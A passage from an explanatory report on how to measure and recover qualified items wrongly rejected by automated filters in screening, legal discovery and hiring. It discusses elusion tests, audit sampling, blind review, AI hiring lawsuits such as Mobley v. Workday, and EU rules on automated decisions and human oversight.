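Some mistakes can be found without accepting any of the rejected cases. For example, researchers can follow rejected applicants' careers. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on AI-assessed interviews, tracked applicants' later success in the labour market and found that the AI tool predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. This measure assumes that success elsewhere reflects what the employer was looking for, and the rejection itself might change a person's career.

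Breast screening offers a more direct check, because a cancer that screening misses may cause symptoms before the next appointment. Doctors call a cancer found this way an *interval cancer*. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read most images, and two read those with the highest scores.

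The interval-cancer results, published in 2026, showed no sign that the AI-supported group had more missed cancers. Both groups had fewer than two interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the rate was slightly lower with AI, although chance could explain the difference. The measure is imperfect because some interval cancers grow after the screening and some slow-growing cancers stay hidden for longer. But these limitations apply to both groups, so the comparison is fair, unlike one based only on accepted cases.

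In the trial, a radiologist still read every low-risk image and could recall the woman for more tests, so the trial did not test letting the AI rule out cases on its own. Its results support using one reader instead of two when the AI rates the risk as low. A clinic that stopped reading those images altogether would miss the cancers that the remaining radiologist catches, and the trial's interval-cancer rate does not measure how many that would be.

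## Sampling and re-screening the rejected items

A missed email or abstract rarely comes to light later, whereas a missed cancer may, so someone has to look for it among the rejected items. The usual method is an *audit sample*, a random selection of rejected items for people to judge. This is much easier than admitting rejected cases at random and waiting to see how they turn out.

### How Blair and Maron found the missing documents

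The lawyers in the train-accident case thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%. They learned this only because Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, searched for the rest.

The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into keyword searches, so the legal team built its own filter. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for more searches as often as they liked. Work on each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied.

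For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained very few relevant documents. Blair and Maron instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Blair and Maron then used the judgments to estimate how many relevant documents those parts contained.

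This method leaves out any relevant documents in the rest of the collection, so average recall was at most 20%. The average covers 40 of the requests, and the researchers used the other 11 to check their methods. Recall on individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one reached the lawyers' target of 75%.

The missed documents often used words the team hadn't thought of. People who criticised the accident called it an "accident", while those who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another search, the researchers found that "trap correction" also appeared in documents as "wire warp", the "shunt correction system" and the "Roman circle method". They spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative terms and stopped because they ran out of time.

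The study took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars. An ordinary audit sample is much cheaper, partly because nobody has to work out where the missing items might be.

### The elusion test step by step

Lawyers call the standard version of this check an *elusion test*, after the elusion rate, which is the share of rejected items that should have passed. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) ran one as part of a literature review on automating literature reviews. They had a group of language models vote on the titles and abstracts of 40,981 records. The models rejected 36,816 records and passed 4,165, of which the researchers accepted 1,767.

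The researchers then drew 500 of the rejected records at random and read them. Two should have passed, which is an elusion rate of 0.4%. To get from there to recall, we scale up the misses and compare them with what the review found:

missed = 2 / 500 × 36,816 ≈ 147

recall = 1,767 / (1,767 + 147) ≈ 92%

Another draw of 500 might easily have contained no misses, or five. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 500 runs from about 0.05% to 1.44%, or between 18 and 529 missed records, so recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%. Zabaleta and Lin report only the 0.4%, which sounds far more reassuring than a recall that might be as low as 77%.

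The researchers chose this combination of models because it missed no relevant records in a test on 1,800 records they had already labelled. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the full labelled set of 2,000 contained only 52 relevant records. A filter that misses 3% of relevant records would pass such a test at least one time in five. The researchers also tried many combinations, which made it more likely that one would get a perfect score by luck.

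It is easy to forget to scale up the misses found in a sample. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed research on using language models to decide whether software is working correctly. They had Claude Opus 4.8 screen 2,245 records, passing 178 and rejecting 2,067. The two authors then screened all the passed records and a random tenth (207) of the rejected ones, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They agreed that 114 of the passed records and one of the rejected ones should go forward.

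The paper gives the model's recall as 99.1%, or 114 out of 115. But the single miss was found by checking only a tenth of the rejected records, which suggests about ten misses in all. Recall is then 114 out of 124, or about 92%, with an interval from roughly 69% to 99%. Mughal and Bilal report that about nine more relevant records, and possibly as many as 50, might remain among those nobody checked, but they don't include these in the recall figure.

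Their one miss was also a borderline case, which they included only after discussing the full text. About half of the records that went forward turned out not to belong in the review, so ten missed records might mean about five missed studies.

### When relevant items are rare

The same elusion rate can mean good recall in one collection and poor recall in another. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic legal discovery, gives an example in which reviewers leave 100,000 documents unread and find 5 relevant ones in a sample of 383 of them.

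| | Many relevant documents | Few relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found by reviewers | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 5 of 383 | 5 of 383 |
| Relevant documents missed | 400 to 3,000 | 400 to 3,000 |
| Recall | 91% to 99% | 57% to 91% |

Missing the same number of items matters much more when there were fewer to find, so a sample size that is adequate for one collection may be far too small for another.

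The test can be almost useless when relevant items are very rare. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on 8,277 records that people had already labelled, so we can work out what an audit would have shown. Only 34 were relevant. The model passed 31 of them, a recall of 91%, and rejected about 7,120 records, including the other three. The elusion rate was about 0.04%.

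A random sample of 500 rejected records could not have produced an estimate of recall close to the truth. The sample would have had about an 80% chance of containing none of the three, and the auditor's best estimate would then have been 100%, with an interval extending down to 37%. If the sample had contained one of them, the estimate would have been 69%.

Grossman and Cormack warn that many people in legal work wrongly believe a sample of about 2,400 documents measures anything to within 2%. The margin is 2% of the whole collection, which is no help when only 2% of the collection is relevant. They calculate that if a sample of 1,600 rejected documents contains no relevant ones, up to 0.23% of the rejected pile could still be relevant, which is 2,300 documents in a pile of a million. Recall would then be at least 81% if reviewers had found 10,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as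 30% if they had found 1,000.

It is better to start from the required recall and work backwards to the sample size. Suppose the lawyers who found 4,000 documents need to show a recall of at least 75%. They can have missed at most 1,333, because 4,000 is 75% of 5,333. That is 1.33% of the 100,000 unread documents, so the upper end of the interval has to be below 1.33%. According to the calculation on the ACEDS page, a sample of 1,078 documents is enough if no more than seven of them are relevant.

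### Errors by the people who read first

An elusion test measures how many qualified items the filter missed, but not how many the reviewer missed. In the running example, the filter rejected 30 of the 100 qualified applicants, and the reviewer accepted 49 of the other 70. Calculating recall from only the 49 accepted and the 30 the filter missed gives 62%. The true figure is 49%, because the reviewer also turned down 21 qualified applicants.

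Lawyers now argue over this. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the dispute with a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents.

| | Documents | Truly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by reviewers | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Testing only the unread documents gives a recall of 76% (250,000 out of 330,000). Sampling all three groups gives 37% (225,000 out of 605,000).

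The author works for a company that provides document-review services and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit when courts require more thorough checks. The example is also rather pessimistic, since 40% of the documents that reviewers marked irrelevant are relevant. Grossman and Cormack suggest that 10% might be more typical. Recall would then be 59%, still well below 76%.

The gap also appears in real reviews. The same article describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test found nothing relevant among the unread documents, giving 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had treated each document, recall was 64%. Contract reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant. The model learned from their decisions, so their mistakes could also affect which documents it selected for review next.

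Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 400 documents from those the reviewers accepted, 400 from those they rejected and 1,600 from those the filter removed. If a keyword search was run before the model, they would add 1,600 from the documents the search excluded. The largest samples come from the groups where relevant documents are likely to be rarest. In the Insulin Pricing litigation, a US judge rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the unread documents and ordered it to sample the full collection.

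An employer could do the same by having someone reassess a few of the applicants its filter rejected and a few its recruiters rejected. This would also show which was rejecting more good applicants, and so whether to adjust the filter or train the recruiters.

### Why auditors should not know which items were rejected

An auditor who knows that a filter has already rejected an application may look for reasons to agree. Suppose this makes them recognise only half of the qualified people in a sample of the 800 rejected applicants. They would estimate the elusion rate at about 1.9% instead of 3.75%, and the filter's recall at 82% instead of 70%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the auditor would judge it with the same bias.

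An auditor who receives only rejected items can guess why they are reading them, even if the filter's decision is hidden. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing rejected items with accepted ones and giving them to an independent reviewer who can't tell which is which. The reviewer also shouldn't see the filter's scores or reasons. Mughal and Bilal did much the same when they screened the passed and rejected records together. Zabaleta and Lin don't describe their audit as blind.

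Their data contain a hint that this could matter. Of the first 2,000 records that Zabaleta and Lin labelled, 2.6% were relevant. At that rate, the remaining 40,981 records would have contained about 1,065 relevant ones, but the researchers accepted 1,767 of those the models passed. The first 2,000 may not have been typical of the rest. The researchers may also have become more lenient with records they knew the models had chosen. If so, some of the 1,767 shouldn't count, and recall was lower than 92%.

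Auditors can also make honest mistakes, and these have a large effect when relevant items are rare. If an auditor wrongly marks one irrelevant record in 250 as relevant, a sample of 500 will contain about two apparent misses even if the filter missed nothing. When Zabaleta and Lin relabelled 250 of their own records 8 to 12 weeks later, one label changed (99.6% agreement). So it would be worth asking a second person to judge every apparent miss, mixed in with other records so that they don't know why they are seeing it. Somebody should also recheck a sample of the records the auditor marked irrelevant, because otherwise the second review can only lower the count of misses.

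Blair and Maron tested their lawyers by giving them some of the same documents several times, and the lawyers' judgments were almost perfectly consistent. This shows that each lawyer had a stable standard, but not that another lawyer would share it. Mughal and Bilal disagreed on about 10% of the records in their review when deciding which to keep. That rate is far higher than the elusion rate they were trying to measure, though many of the disagreements probably concerned records the model had passed, where close calls are more common.

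### Running a second filter over the rejected pile

Random sampling finds few of the wrongly rejected items. Zabaleta and Lin read 500 records to find two, and at that rate they would have to read every rejected record to find the estimated 147. Reviewers could also run a different filter over the rejected items and read only what it passes.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared several ways of screening 1,131 records for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. A paper went forward to full-text reading if at least one of four screening methods selected it: the lead reviewer, a team of four student assistants who divided up the records, one run of ChatGPT 5.4, or one run of Gemini 3. The researchers obtained and read 859 papers and judged 316 eligible.

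The lead reviewer, the student team and ChatGPT each found about 260 of the 316. The gain from a second screening depended on who or what did it.

| Screening methods combined | Eligible papers found, out of 316 | Records passed, out of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and student team | 310 | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and ChatGPT | 307 | 648 |
| Gemini and ChatGPT | 295 | 820 |
| Two identical runs of ChatGPT | 276 | 548 |

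The lead reviewer and the students tended to miss different papers, so each recovered most of what the other had missed. Running ChatGPT again recovered only 15 of the 55 papers it had missed the first time. (The table somewhat flatters the methods that helped to choose which papers to read, because the researchers couldn't count an eligible paper that all four had rejected.)

Similar filters can also make a review look more complete than it is. If two screeners make unrelated mistakes, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of how many items both missed, a method called *capture-recapture*. The lead reviewer found 262 eligible papers, including 212 of the students' 260, or about 82%. If the lead also found 82% of all eligible papers, there were about 321, slightly more than the 316 the researchers knew about. The same calculation for the two ChatGPT runs gives 277. Together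 the runs had found 276, so the estimate implies that they missed almost nothing, but both had missed the same 40 known papers.

None of the four original methods passed any of the remaining 209 records. When ChatGPT later worked through the records ten at a time, it passed 13 of them. Figalová and colleagues reread the titles and abstracts of those 13 and found that 11 were clearly outside the scope of the review. They couldn't rule out the other two because they had not read the full papers.

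Two possible misses in 209 records is encouraging, but it isn't an elusion rate, because nobody reread the 196 records that ChatGPT rejected again. Nobody checked the earlier title screening either, in which the lead reviewer removed 4,160 of the original 5,291 records by reading only their titles. If even 1% of those were eligible, the review lost about 42 papers at that stage, compared with the two it might have lost later. An audit should therefore cover every stage that removes items, including stages that seem too simple to go wrong.

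### When a lower threshold is not enough

An employer worried about missed applicants might lower the filter's threshold instead of adding a second filter. This works if the missed applicants are just below the threshold, but a different screening method may select people whom the first one ranks much lower.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of screening résumés with the same language model. In the *one-call* method, the model reads the résumé and the job advert together, gives two scores and passes the applicant if the scores average at least 0.75. In the *two-agent* method, one copy of the model is given only the résumé and represents the applicant, while another is given only the advert and asks questions. Fixed rules then turn the two copies' changing scores into a decision.

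Gao and Jiang ran both methods three times on 191 borderline applications, each a résumé paired with a job. With GPT-5.5, the two-agent method passed 26.2% of applications and the one-call method passed 4.5%. They then lowered the one-call threshold to 0.59 so that both methods passed the same number overall. At that threshold, the one-call method selected 43 applications in all three runs and the two-agent method selected 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups.

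The researchers tried every other threshold on the one-call score, and none recovered the set of applications that the two-agent method consistently selected. At best, the applications chosen by both methods made up 44% of those chosen by either. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best figure was 36%. A low enough threshold would let all 36 applications through, but it would also admit many that the two-agent method had rejected, and an employer who wanted the 36 would have to read those too.

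This doesn't show that the two-agent method recovers better applicants. The researchers constructed the résumés and had no record of how anyone would have done in an interview or a job. The two-agent method also rejected some strong résumés that the one-call method had passed. To recover applicants, it would make more sense to add its choices to the first filter's than to use them instead.

Some of the two-agent method's extra selections were also unstable. Gao and Jiang ran the method three more times on the applications it had consistently selected. With GPT-5.5, all 24 applications that both methods had selected passed every time, but only 7 of the 12 unique to the two-agent method did. An applicant recovered by a second filter may therefore have been selected partly by chance.

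Before the conversation began, the two-agent method rejected any résumé that named fewer than 10% of the required skills. This rule stopped 203 of the 600 applications in the full experiment, nine of them borderline. A second filter that uses the same kind of keyword rule as the first can't help people whom that rule wrongly excludes. The two-agent method also used a median of eight model calls per borderline application, instead of one.

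### Targeted review and the harm it can find

Reviewers can also choose items that seem especially likely to have been wrongly rejected, such as those just below the threshold or those on which two models disagree. Blair and Maron similarly sampled the parts of the collection where they expected to find many relevant documents.

One claim from August 2026 is that targeted review can find 55% of harmed candidates by checking 5% of decisions. That would be about eleven times as many as a random sample of the same size would find.

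But that 55% depends on a definition of who was harmed, and it covers only the people who meet that definition. Suppose a method counts an applicant as harmed if the filter would have passed the same résumé under a different name. The method might be good at finding that kind of discrimination, but it would not count a qualified person whom the filter rejects under every name because of a career break. If the definition covers 20 of the 30 qualified people rejected in the running example, finding 55% of those 20 means finding 11 people, or 37% of all 30.

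A better targeting method can't fix this, because it would only find more of the same 20 people. The employer also can't scale up the results, because the checked cases aren't a random sample. Suppose reviewers check the 50 most suspicious rejections and find 11 qualified people. Applying that 22% rate to all 800 rejected applicants would give an estimate of 176 qualified people, when the actual number is 30.

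### Appeals from people outside the process

Rejected applicants often have information about themselves that the filter lacked, so an employer could let them request a human review. These requests would direct reviewers to particular cases without a search through all the rejected applications.

The difficulty is that people have to know they were rejected, suspect a mistake and think it worth complaining. Suppose 40 of the 800 rejected applicants appeal, including 3 of the 30 who are qualified. If the reviewer recognises all three, the employer has recovered 10% of the people its filter wrongly rejected. The success rate of appeals is 7.5%, twice the elusion rate, because in this example qualified people are more likely to appeal. It could also be lower than the elusion rate if confident but unqualified people are the ones who complain. (These numbers are invented.)

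Excluding an abstract doesn't prompt an appeal, and a child whose case an agency wrongly dismisses is unlikely to make one. In a lawsuit, however, the other side can object that documents are missing. Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that a party has always been able to challenge a search if the documents it received give it reason to think that sources are missing. But the party doesn't know what the other side's collection contains, so it has to rely on clues.

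The ACEDS article on elusion tests suggests using AI to look for clues to missing documents, such as an email that mentions an attachment nobody handed over, or an unexplained gap in someone's messages. Reviewers can use such clues in the passed set to learn about the rejected items, but only those that left a trace there.

Reviewers who handle appeals have the same problem as auditors, since they know that the filter rejected the applicant. An employer could reduce the effect of knowing this by mixing appeals with new applications and hiding the original score. It should also let applicants add information, since a reviewer who sees only the original résumé may make the same mistake as the filter.

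### What each check costs and misses

| Check | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Reading many correct rejections, about 27 applications for each qualified person in the running example | Most individual mistakes, though it can estimate how many there are |
| Second filter | Running it on the whole pile and reading what it passes | Mistakes that both filters make |
| Targeted review | Deciding what counts as a mistake and finding likely cases | Mistakes outside that definition |
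| Appeals | Reading each appeal, plus the effort appellants have to make | People who don't know or don't complain |

Only a random sample can show how much the other checks have missed, so an employer that wants to recover qualified applicants should probably combine random sampling with one of those checks. Suppose it has time to reread 100 of the 800 rejected applications. It reads the 60 that a second filter ranks highest and finds 12 qualified people, then reads 40 of the other 740 at random and finds one. The best estimate is that 18 or 19 of those 740 applicants were qualified.

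With only 40 applications in the random part, the true number could be anywhere from one to nearly 100. An employer that uses the same filter for 20 similar vacancies could take 40 applications from each and combine the results. If it found 20 qualified people among those 800, the range would narrow to between about 11 and 28 per vacancy. The employer could then tell whether the filter rejects a handful of good applicants or most of them, though it would still know little about any one vacancy.

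## What surveys, lawsuits and regulators reveal about review in practice

Few employers publish samples of the applications their filters rejected. Public debate about hiring software relies on surveys instead, and especially on the claim that 75% of applications are never seen by a person.

### Where the 75% figure comes from

TechRadar's *'75% of resumes never reach a human'* credits the figure to a survey of 1,000 American job seekers by Global Work AI, a job-search service. A survey like this shows at best what applicants believe, because they know if they got a quick rejection or no reply, but not whether anybody opened the application.

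Another version of the claim is that applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to collect and manage applications, reject 75% of résumés before a person sees them. Entrepreneur's *The More Efficient Hiring Becomes, the More Invisible Candidates Feel* says that career coaches often cite this version and that it is almost certainly untrue, at least as most people understand it. The author's company, Enhancv, interviewed 25 American recruiters, and 23 of them (92%) said their systems don't automatically reject résumés for their content or formatting.

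With only 25 recruiters surveyed, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%, even if Enhancv had picked them at random. The claim is also narrow, because a recruiter could truthfully make it about a system that rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about work permits, or one that ranks weak matches so low that nobody reaches them.

Most of the companies behind these figures also sell hiring products. Global Work AI and Enhancv sell services to job seekers, and Greenhouse, which ran another survey discussed below, sells hiring software to employers. Their figures may still be accurate, but none comes from a log of which applications people opened.

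### How both sides can be right

A recruiter can truthfully say that the software rejected no one even if most applications went unread. According to Entrepreneur, entry-level jobs routinely attract 400 to 600 applications, and many recruiters stop reading once they have a shortlist. Suppose 600 people apply, and the recruiter reads the 150 applications at the top of a ranked queue, finds enough good candidates and closes the vacancy. The other 450 applicants, 75% of the total, get a standard rejection email although no one read their applications.

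The order of the queue determines who those 450 people are. In the running example of 1,000 applicants, the 200 with the highest scores include 70 of the 100 qualified people. A recruiter who read the first 200 applications to arrive would find about 20. A recruiter who can't finish the queue can therefore miss far fewer qualified people when it is ranked than when it isn't.

However, applicants can improve their place in the arrival order by applying sooner, while a model that ranks career changers low may do so every time they apply. The Entrepreneur article rejects the 75% claim but acknowledges that rigid matching can hide good candidates. It describes people over 40 who look overqualified and people changing careers, some of whom hear nothing for a year.

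In a 2026 Greenhouse survey reported by IT Brew, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. The survey covered 665 recruiters and hiring managers and 1,200 job seekers. It measured confidence, not how many qualified people the systems reject. The result is slightly surprising, because the experiments on selection neglect suggested that reviewers rarely think about what they can't see. The question may have prompted recruiters' doubts by mentioning rejected candidates, much as Enke's hint reminded people of the hidden numbers.

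According to IT Brew, the consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing an AI tool that finds candidates with its own manual selection, and found that the tool left out people the firm's reviewers preferred. It then worked with the vendor to change the algorithm. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the reviewers' choices were better, and adjusting the tool to agree with them may also reproduce their mistakes.

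### What applicants allege against Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose records that a survey can't obtain. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes human resources software, in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 positions since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. Four other people over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs and almost never got an interview. Each says they met the requirements for at least one job that sent them an automated rejection email.

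Mobley also says that some rejections arrived within hours of his application, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). That speed suggests automatic rejection, but the timing of an email is weak evidence of whether a person made the decision, because a recruiter can reject a batch of applications in minutes and an employer can delay an automatic rejection for a week.

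According to the order, a feature called Candidate Skills Match uses AI to compare the skills in a job advert with those in an application. It shows the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or that the result is pending or the application couldn't be scored. Employers can switch the feature off or ignore it.

Workday says its AI can't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. The applicants point to a statement on its website that it can speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (To disposition an application is to give it a final status, such as rejected.) Both statements could be true if an employer sets a rule and the software applies it to every application. The employer would have participated, but nobody would have looked at the individual applicants. The order doesn't indicate whether this happens or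 how often.

Workday also told the court that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the period the case covers. This figure doesn't help us assess the 75% claim either, because it includes applications that a person read and turned down.

### What the court has decided

In 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The court said Workday would not be liable as an agent for providing a spreadsheet that only sorts people by criteria the employer chose.

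In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. Someone belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the person automatically. The group therefore includes people no reviewer saw, but excludes anyone removed only by criteria the employer chose.

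Applicants can ask for an order stopping the practice without showing that they were qualified, because the court treats the injury as losing the chance to compete on equal terms. Their qualifications may matter, though, if they want damages. Recall measures only how many qualified people a filter rejects, so a filter with perfect recall could still have injured someone in the legal sense.

In March 2026, the court held that applicants as well as employees can bring this kind of age claim (HR Dive, 2026). It also dismissed some California claims and one disability claim, but let the applicants amend them. In June it allowed the amended California claims to go ahead (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July it refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

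| Question | Applicants | Workday | Court, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rejects people? | Employers delegate some rejections to Workday's tools | Employers make every decision | The allegation is plausible enough to proceed |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes | No, they consider only qualifications | Undecided |
| Can applicants bring this kind of age claim? | Yes | No | Yes |
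| Can applicants sue as a group? | Yes | No | Provisionally, for the age claim only |

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. In September 2026 the applicants also asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court could decide once whether it discriminates.

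Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the existing age group. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### Why it is hard to prove who was screened

Workday argued in its November filings that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the people who joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, among the employers described in the applicants' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the three disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Applicants said that employers in both groups either rejected them or did not reply.

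If those numbers are right, more than four in five of the employers rejected or ignored applicants without using any of these features. That is a reason not to assume that software caused every unexplained rejection, but it is weak evidence about whether the features harmed anyone. If 242 people apply for one job, 241 will be unsuccessful with or without a filter, but a biased filter changes who those 241 people are. Detecting that would require comparing how often older and younger applicants got through.

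Nobody has done that comparison in this case. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case doesn't include it. In 2025 the court suggested using graduation dates or years of experience as a substitute. The court also noted that Workday could see which customers had enabled AI features, and could look up a person's Candidate Skills Match rating with the customer's consent. So at least some ratings are on record, but an applicant usually can't see them.

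Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* cites experts who think many applicants don't know that employers use AI software, which may explain why there are so few lawsuits.

### The claim that scores are credit reports

In another case, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in a California court in January 2026, seeking to give applicants access to their own scores. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on two California laws and a federal law about reports that companies compile on people.

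The applicants allege that Eightfold secretly scored their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They also accuse the company of compiling data from social media and other websites and giving them no chance to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They further allege that the platform filtered out lower-ranked candidates before any person reviewed them. Eightfold denies the allegations, Bloomberg Government reports. By April 2026 the case also had a federal court number, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

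If a court agreed that the scores were consumer reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require employers to give applicants a copy of their report before rejecting them because of it. This would include applicants no recruiter ever saw. Someone whose file listed the wrong employer could then point out the mistake before being rejected. The law would help much less if the facts were right but the model gave too much weight to a career break.

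### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies that sell scores have tended to answer that only their customers make the decisions.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held, it told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last claim in December 2023 (C-634/21).

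The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried that the woman would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed to have made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score.

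An automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

### What the ruling means for a reviewer with a shortlist

The SCHUFA case was about loans, so applying it to hiring involves some guesswork. But the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects. Suppose a vendor scores 1,000 applicants and a recruiter receives the 200 top-scoring ones. The recruiter reads all 200 carefully and turns down 130.

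The employer relied entirely on the score to reject 800 people, because the recruiter accepted all those rejections without knowing who the people were. The recruiter's judgment looks independent only for the 200 people the filter passed, since the recruiter disagreed with the filter on 65% of them. The employer's best defence under the SCHUFA ruling would be evidence of how carefully the recruiter treats candidates, but that evidence covers only those 200.

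The same reasoning should apply when a recruiter reads the top 200 of 1,000 ranked applications and stops. The score determined which 800 went unread, so it seems weak for the employer to reply that it rejected nobody automatically and simply ran out of time. That reply would be stronger if the recruiter had read applications in order of arrival, because no automated assessment would then have determined which ones went unread.

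Experiments on whether people follow scores don't settle the question. The European professionals described earlier didn't rely much on the AI's grades, but they could see every candidate they were choosing between.

In principle, then, the ruling covers applicants rejected by the filter. But like the appeals described earlier, the right to human intervention helps only applicants who know about the decision and ask for a review. The ruling doesn't require the employer to look for others with the same problem.

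### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act applies before anyone complains. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
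- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system.

The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027.

A rejection is an output, like a recommendation, so Article 14 arguably requires that a person be able to reverse it. A system that deletes low-scoring applications or hides them from everyone would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the requirement does not itself oblige anyone to look for rejections worth reversing. An employer could keep all 800 rejected applications behind a "show all" button, train its recruiters well, and never have anyone press the button. Article 14 does not set a number of rejected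 cases to check. It requires two people to confirm results from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, but not from hiring systems.

*Better Together?*, a legal article by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) with the same title as the child-protection experiment mentioned earlier, argues that oversight might make decisions fairer because an overseer can correct bias, take responsibility, and show empathy for a person's circumstances. The article concludes that the Act only partly supports these aims. Among other gaps, the Act gives too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

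A hard cut affects the three aims differently. An employer can still name someone responsible for the 800 rejections. But nobody can show empathy for an applicant who took two years off to care for a parent if the filter has already removed them. A reviewer can also correct only some of the filter's bias.

Other parts of the Act may help rejected applicants more than Article 14. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if it significantly affects them. However, an employer's logs might not list everyone a particular search left out, which is the record the auditor in Barcelona lacked.

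### Treating reviewed decisions as automated

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, set a demanding standard for oversight in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper treats oversight as "meaningful" only if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and a signature at the end of the process isn't enough. The paper doesn't interpret the law.

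The paper argues that a decision can still be automated when a human supervises it. A system that presents "filtered options" has already taken several steps before a person chooses, and it can steer that choice in ways that are hard to notice. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper recommends a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions alone and add effective oversight on that basis.

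Formal authority to override may also have little effect. The paper describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. These advisers were responsible for every case, so access to all cases doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct them.

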